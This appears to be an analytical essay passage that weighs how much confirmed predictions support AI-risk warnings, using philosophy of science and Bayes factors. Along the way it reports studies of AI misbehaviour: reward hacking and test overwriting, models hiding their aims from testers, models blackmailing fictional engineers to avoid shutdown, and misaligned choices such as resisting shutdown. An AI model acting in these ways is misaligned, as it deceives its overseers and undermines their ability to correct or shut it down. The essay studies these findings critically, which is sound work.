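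The near miss must also involve the mechanism that the author described. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The incident is good evidence for earlier warnings that faulty sensors could start a war. It does not support Wiener's claim about a machine that wins on points, because the system was not designed to win anything.

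The hardest excuse to judge is that the warning prevented the disaster. We can sometimes test this by removing the precaution. If someone runs Sims's program without letting the creatures settle first and they start falling over again, the precaution was working.

Nobody can rerun history without the warning, so we have to look for records of people who changed their plans because of it, and for similar cases where people ignored it and the harm occurred. As far as the public knows, no country has let a learning machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons. To credit Wiener with helping to prevent this, we would need to find officials who considered the idea and dropped it because of an argument like his, since generals have other reasons for wanting to keep that decision to themselves.

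## Deciding how much a confirmed prediction proves

Stuart Russell's 2014 argument about neglected variables fits both the vibrating soccer robot and the robot arm that flipped its Lego block. Russell had long known about the soccer robot when he made the argument, so philosophers would say he accommodated that case. They would say he predicted failures like the flipped block, which came three years later. They disagree about whether the prediction should count for more.

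### Whether the order matters

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell thought a theory that predicted a surprising result had to be true, because it could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 John Maynard Keynes explained the appeal of Whewell's view by saying that people who propose a theory before they see the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason supports the theory. If they were only guessing, making the guess first adds no support.

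Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, judged whole research programmes. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters keep throughout, and a protective belt of claims that they adjust when evidence goes against them. An adjustment counts as progress only if it also predicts a new and unexpected fact. This test is useful for assessing the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable. They explain chatbots' friendliness by pointing out that developers trained the chatbots to sound friendly. By Lakatos's standard, that explanation earns credit only if it also implies something new, such as that the friendliness will disappear in a certain kind of task, and researchers then find that it does.

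John Worrall thinks that how much evidence supports a theory depends on whether the theorist needed it to build the theory. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists can calculate it from the light and dark fringes in an experiment. Those fringes support the calculated wavelength only if there are other reasons to believe that light is a wave. By contrast, the planets' occasional backward motion across the sky follows directly from Copernicus's central idea, because we watch them from a planet that periodically passes them. Ptolemy's astronomy needed extra circles, adjusted to fit the same motion. On Worrall's view, the backward motion fully supports Copernicus, even though astronomers had known about it long before him.

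By this standard, the soccer robot supports Russell's general argument as much as the flipped block does. He knew about the robot, but he could have derived his conclusion about neglected variables without it. Neither case supports a claim about which variable the next machine will exploit, because people found both loopholes by watching a machine use them.

### Coins and archers

Patrick Maher used a coin example to argue that correctly predicting results is stronger evidence than accounting for results already known. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down 100 results before the first toss, ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both people forecast heads for the last toss, but we would trust only the one who wrote the list in advance.

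Maher takes the list as evidence of a reliable method. Such methods must be extremely rare, but 99 lucky guesses in a row are even rarer. The same reasoning works for shorter runs. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a method that always predicts a coin toss. A guesser gets ten tosses right about once in 1,024 attempts, so a randomly chosen person who gets ten right has about an even chance of having the method.

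Roger White compares theorists to archers who aim at the truth with varying skill. When a theory fits a result, that is some evidence that the theorist's aim is good, but only if she did not design the theory to fit that result. White thinks this evidence would be useful even to someone who knew everything scientists knew at the time, because nobody can fully check how reliable their reasoning and instruments are.

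Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. Anyone can now see the pattern, so we trust the person who watched the tosses about as much as the person who predicted them. Specification gaming now has an obvious pattern too. Wiener had no list of cases to extend in 1964, so his warning depended on his reasoning. Someone who says today that the next badly written score will be gamed is extending that pattern, and is about as believable on that point as Wiener would be.

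In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall replied that Maher had found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters, and that Maher's account was a less well-formulated version of Worrall's own. Other critics think it odd that support for a theory should depend on what its author happened to know or intend. In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus report considerable disagreement on the question.

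The two sides can mostly be reconciled for old claims about machines. Anyone can check Russell's argument about neglected variables on paper, so its date adds little. But to tell whether Wiener or Yudkowsky is good at judging machines that do not exist yet, we have to look at their earlier judgements, and it matters a great deal whether they made them before they knew the answer.

Accommodation, or fitting a theory to known data, has one practical weakness, which is that people who must explain an awkward fact are tempted to force the fit. Chemists did this when they proposed that phlogiston, the substance that burning supposedly released, had negative weight. But accommodation can also be sound. If someone draws many tickets from an urn and a third are black, the draws are good evidence that about a third of all the tickets are black, even though she based her estimate on them.

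### The Bayes factor

The Bayes factor measures how strongly an observation favours one theory over another. It is the probability of the observation E if theory H₁ is true, divided by its probability if H₂ is true:

Bayes factor = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂).

We update a belief by converting its probability to odds and multiplying the odds by the Bayes factor. A probability of 20 per cent gives odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25.

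Suppose H₁ is the theory that advanced machines will pursue the wrong goals with catastrophic results, and H₂ is the ordinary engineering view that badly specified scores are a common fault that people find and correct. For simplicity, someone considers only these two and gives H₁ a probability of 20 per cent and H₂ 80 per cent. The probabilities here are invented to illustrate the method.

| Claim | Probability on H₁ | Probability on H₂ | Bayes factor if it comes true | Belief in H₁ if it comes true | Belief in H₁ if it fails |
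|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies will be gamed | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 22% | 8% |
| Models will hide their aims from testers, although nobody trained them to | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 56% | 12% |

The general claim is very likely to come true, so its success should hardly change our beliefs. We would have learned much more if it had failed. Supporters of the catastrophic theory did risk being wrong when they made the claim, but engineers took nearly the same risk.

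Fifteen independent successes, each with a Bayes factor of 1.12, would together be slightly stronger evidence than one success with a factor of 5. But fifteen cases of gaming are not independent. After the first few, both sides become more confident that the next proxy will be gamed, so each new case does less to distinguish between them.

The result also depends on the date. The figure of 0.85 is reasonable for an engineer who had heard about the soccer robot. If an engineer in 1960 would have said 0.5, the same success would have raised a belief from 20 per cent to 32 per cent.

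In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out a problem with using old evidence in this way. Once people know that a proxy was gamed, they give that fact a probability of 1 on either theory. The Bayes factor is then also 1, so well-known evidence could never support anything. Colin Howson proposed using the probabilities people would have if they did not know the evidence. For an old warning, this means estimating the background expectation from texts of the time. Anyone who estimates it from memory has to ignore a known outcome, which Fischhoff's students did badly.

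### The smiley-face argument

Yudkowsky's case against Hibbard contains several claims, and later evidence bears on them very differently.

| Part of Yudkowsky's argument | Evidence so far | Who else expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A recogniser of smiles is only a proxy, and strong optimisation will separate it from what people want | Supported by the curves of Gao and colleagues, and by the flattery in the GPT-4o update | Nearly everyone who knew Goodhart's law or had trained an agent; Hibbard gave similar warnings in 2001 |
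| A machine may know what people mean and do something else | Supported by o3, which admitted that its plan did not follow the user's intention | Anyone who thought that a program repeats whatever its training rewarded |
| A machine will seem to work while it is weak, then override people's wishes once it is strong | Untested at the level of power he described | Few people outside the debate about superintelligence |
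| The result will be a catastrophe, such as a galaxy full of smileys | Untested | Hibbard agreed that a very powerful machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous |

Rival views also led people to expect the claims that have been supported, so the Bayes factors for those claims are close to 1. Yudkowsky's claim that the machine's behaviour changes once it becomes powerful would distinguish his theory from ordinary engineering, but nobody has observed such a change at the scale he meant.

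Well-behaved language models do not settle the argument in Hibbard's favour either, because both he and Yudkowsky would have expected good behaviour at this stage. Hibbard had replied that a sufficiently intelligent machine could learn to agree with people if it were rewarded for agreeing, and GPT-4's sensible answers fit that fairly well. But Yudkowsky also expected a weak machine to please its programmers.

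Researchers could test a small version of the disputed claim by training a program to please a simulated judge, then giving it a new ability to alter the judge. If the program kept pleasing the judge without altering it, that would be weak evidence against Yudkowsky, since a program that could not understand its new ability would behave the same way.

Hibbard's 2012 concession should not count as a confirmation, because he was responding to other people's arguments, not to the behaviour of any machine.

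### Authors who share a source

Suppose two writers each make a specific prediction with a Bayes factor of 5, and both predictions come true. If the predictions are independent, the factors multiply to 25, and a 20 per cent belief rises to 86 per cent. If the second writer only restated the first one's prediction, the combined factor is still 5, and the belief rises only to 56 per cent.

Much of the literature on superintelligence is closer to restatement. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, describes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as presenting somewhat developed and adjusted versions of Yudkowsky's arguments. A shared example also suggests restatement, since both writers imagined a machine that forces people's faces into smiles. If a machine ever did this, their two predictions would count as one success.

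Old texts can also affect which outcomes people record. For one 2026 experiment, researchers gave a language model well-known writing on AI safety and had it write thousands of test questions about the risks described there. One question came from *AI 2027*, in which an AI wonders how to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers who test for what earlier writers feared are more likely to find it than a failure nobody had imagined. Their findings can still be true, but the record will contain more matches with famous warnings than it would if people had searched without them.

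### Machines that have read the warnings

Language models learn from text that includes science fiction about murderous computers and essays about machines that deceive their makers. A model that behaves like those machines may be imitating them. Researchers have tested this in several ways since 2025.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues further trained several Anthropic models on two sets of documents written by another model. One set described a fictional world in which Anthropic's model Claude often games its reward, and the other described a world in which it never does. The documents discussed gaming but contained no demonstrations of it. In one of the most capable models, gaming on a set of invented tasks rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent with the first set and fell to 3.5 per cent with the second. One of the other models did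 not game more after training on the first set, and the researchers could not explain why.

More serious misbehaviour remained rare. After simplified further training, a model that had read the documents about gaming tried to overwrite a programming test in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent for a model that had not. More realistic training reduced this to zero or nearly zero. Hu and colleagues called the work preliminary and acknowledged that they had used an unusually large amount of text.

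In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment using the questions based on AI safety texts. They trained four language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the material about AI in each model's training data. Each question offered an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any assistant training. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

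| Training text | Questions covered by the synthetic documents | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of bad behaviour had a modest effect, and only on the questions with matching documents. After training as an assistant, the model that had read those stories made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Removing discussion of AI is the more relevant comparison, because it approximates a world in which nobody wrote the warnings. This cut misaligned choices by 14 and 18 percentage points. But the filter removed about 9 per cent of the training text, including ordinary discussion of AI as well as stories about evil computers, so it is unclear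 how much of the drop is due to the old warnings. The models were also small, and choosing between two written answers is very different from acting.

Anthropic explains its blackmail results similarly. In a 2025 test, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers who were going to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that safety training had not covered this kind of task, so Claude relied on what it had learned in pretraining. They thought it had "most likely" learned from science fiction to expect such behaviour. They had two pieces of evidence. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about admirable AIs, also reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

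This is decent evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but it doesn't establish that other stories had caused the problem, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes a firmer statement from the company, which mainly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical post is more cautious and is the better source to follow.

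Anthropic's November 2025 study of models that learned to game their tasks suggests that text has a more specific influence. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports its hypothesis that models learn from their initial training text to associate gaming with other bad behaviour, so a model that starts to game its score also begins to act like the kind of character who would. Inoculation prompting, in this case a single added line, cut the other misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the models still gamed their scores more than 99 per cent of the time. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) adds that documents which broke the association eliminated the wider misbehaviour. If the hypothesis is right, the rewards caused the gaming, and text influenced what other behaviour followed from it.

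A model can pick up behavior from texts that aren't about machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on 6,000 stories about human characters, some helpful and some dismissive. In certain situations, the helpful characters talked about bees and the dismissive ones talked about crows. The model's assistant persona took up habits from the characters it resembled. So a model could have learned from ordinary novels to deceive people, even if nobody had written about dangerous computers.

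Imitation cannot explain the older evidence, because Sims's creatures, the bicycle and the circling boat were not trained on text. It is a serious alternative explanation mainly for language models that blackmail or deceive people, and those are the results that could have favoured the catastrophic theory most. In the invented example, hiding aims from testers had a probability of 0.1 on the engineering view. If imitation raises this to 0.4, the Bayes factor falls from 5 to 1.25, and a 20 per cent belief rises to only 24 per cent instead of 56.

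A model that deceives people because it has read about deceptive machines is still dangerous, and anyone who warned of deceptive machines was right that they would exist. But most of these authors argued that deception would follow from a machine's pursuit of its goal. If imitation caused the deception, the cause differs from the mechanism on the claim sheet.

### What carries over to other claims

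The catastrophic theory claims that proxies will fail and that the failures will be disastrous. Suppose somebody thinks a certain proxy has a 90 per cent chance of failing, and that a failure would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of both is 9 per cent. If the proxy then fails, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 10 per cent. The theory is now slightly more probable, although nobody has learned anything about whether failures cause catastrophes.

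Lange used Nelson Goodman's term "arbitrary conjunction" for a statement whose parts lend each other no support, such as "the sun is made of helium and 17 is prime." The parts of the smiley-face argument are more closely connected. The idea that a machine pursues its score by taking it literally explains both why it would flatter people now and why it might alter their faces later. But the claim that a machine could become powerful enough to fill a galaxy has a separate basis, so confirming the claim about proxies doesn't support it.

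Maher's argument suggests that success can also carry over between predictions made by the same method, because a good prediction is evidence for the method that produced it. Wiener based his prediction that machines would pursue goals literally on how a game-playing program chooses moves, which is little evidence about unemployment. The success of that prediction should make us take his other remarks about learning machines more seriously, but not his remarks about unemployment.

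### The dispute over deferring to Yudkowsky

Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, published his post in June 2022, after Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people estimating this risk should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who was intelligent and had spent a lot of time on the subject. His evidence included these predictions:

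- In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would exceed human abilities, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small group with a few deep insights and little computing power to produce an AI that would quickly transform the world.

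The dates in the first two predictions have passed, and Garfinkel counted both as failures. He thought the third was very likely to fail too, because recent progress has required huge amounts of data and computing power. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction, but Garfinkel still considered it relevant because it was so similar to the later one about AI.

He acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a full survey would give a better impression. The examples are therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky has sometimes been badly overconfident, but poor evidence of how often. The post also notes that Hanson had praised an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

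The most persistent critic in the comments, whom others call Richard, agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that anyone who makes big claims in a new field will have a mixed track record, and that people with clean records have mostly avoided making such claims. He added that hindsight makes it hard to appreciate how much worse the rest of us would have been at inventing the arguments. He thought we defer to people mainly to find out which ideas deserve attention, so we should discount Yudkowsky's confidence but still give his general outlook a lot of weight.

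Another commenter, Rohin, replied that this suits researchers better than people who have to spend money. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent. If so, preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity matters in only one future in 10,000, because in the rest AI kills everyone anyway. That divides the value of such work by 10,000, whereas a 50 per cent chance of doom divides it by two. Richard guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95 per cent, which would still divide the value by 20. He suggested that funders split their resources among several outlooks instead of adopting any one person's probabilities. Rohin agreed that this was reasonable, but said someone still has to decide how large each share should be.

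Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not properly supported its main conclusion, because it did little to weigh Yudkowsky's failed predictions against his long study of the subject. Garfinkel stood by the rest, including the point that being first with an idea does not make someone a reliable judge of it. For example, the first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Someone who was first may be attached to the idea, or may have reached it early because they were too confident.

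Some commenters had defended Yudkowsky by pointing to how many people he had persuaded to work on AI safety. Garfinkel asked them to imagine that Yudkowsky had written everything but published nothing, and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into the heads of his actual readers. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, Garfinkel argued, but we would have exactly as much reason to trust his predictions.

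Garfinkel is right that originality and reliability are different, and Richard is right that a list of failures can't measure originality. Credit for proposing a mechanism depends on whether the argument is sound and on how few people had thought of it. Yudkowsky deserves that credit for distinguishing between recognising a smile and valuing what it stands for, whatever happened to nanotechnology. Credit for a person's probabilities depends on how often their forecasts come true, and Yudkowsky's dated forecasts in Garfinkel's sample did badly. Someone choosing a research topic could reasonably start with his arguments, but a funder who needs an estimate of the chance of extinction should not simply adopt his.
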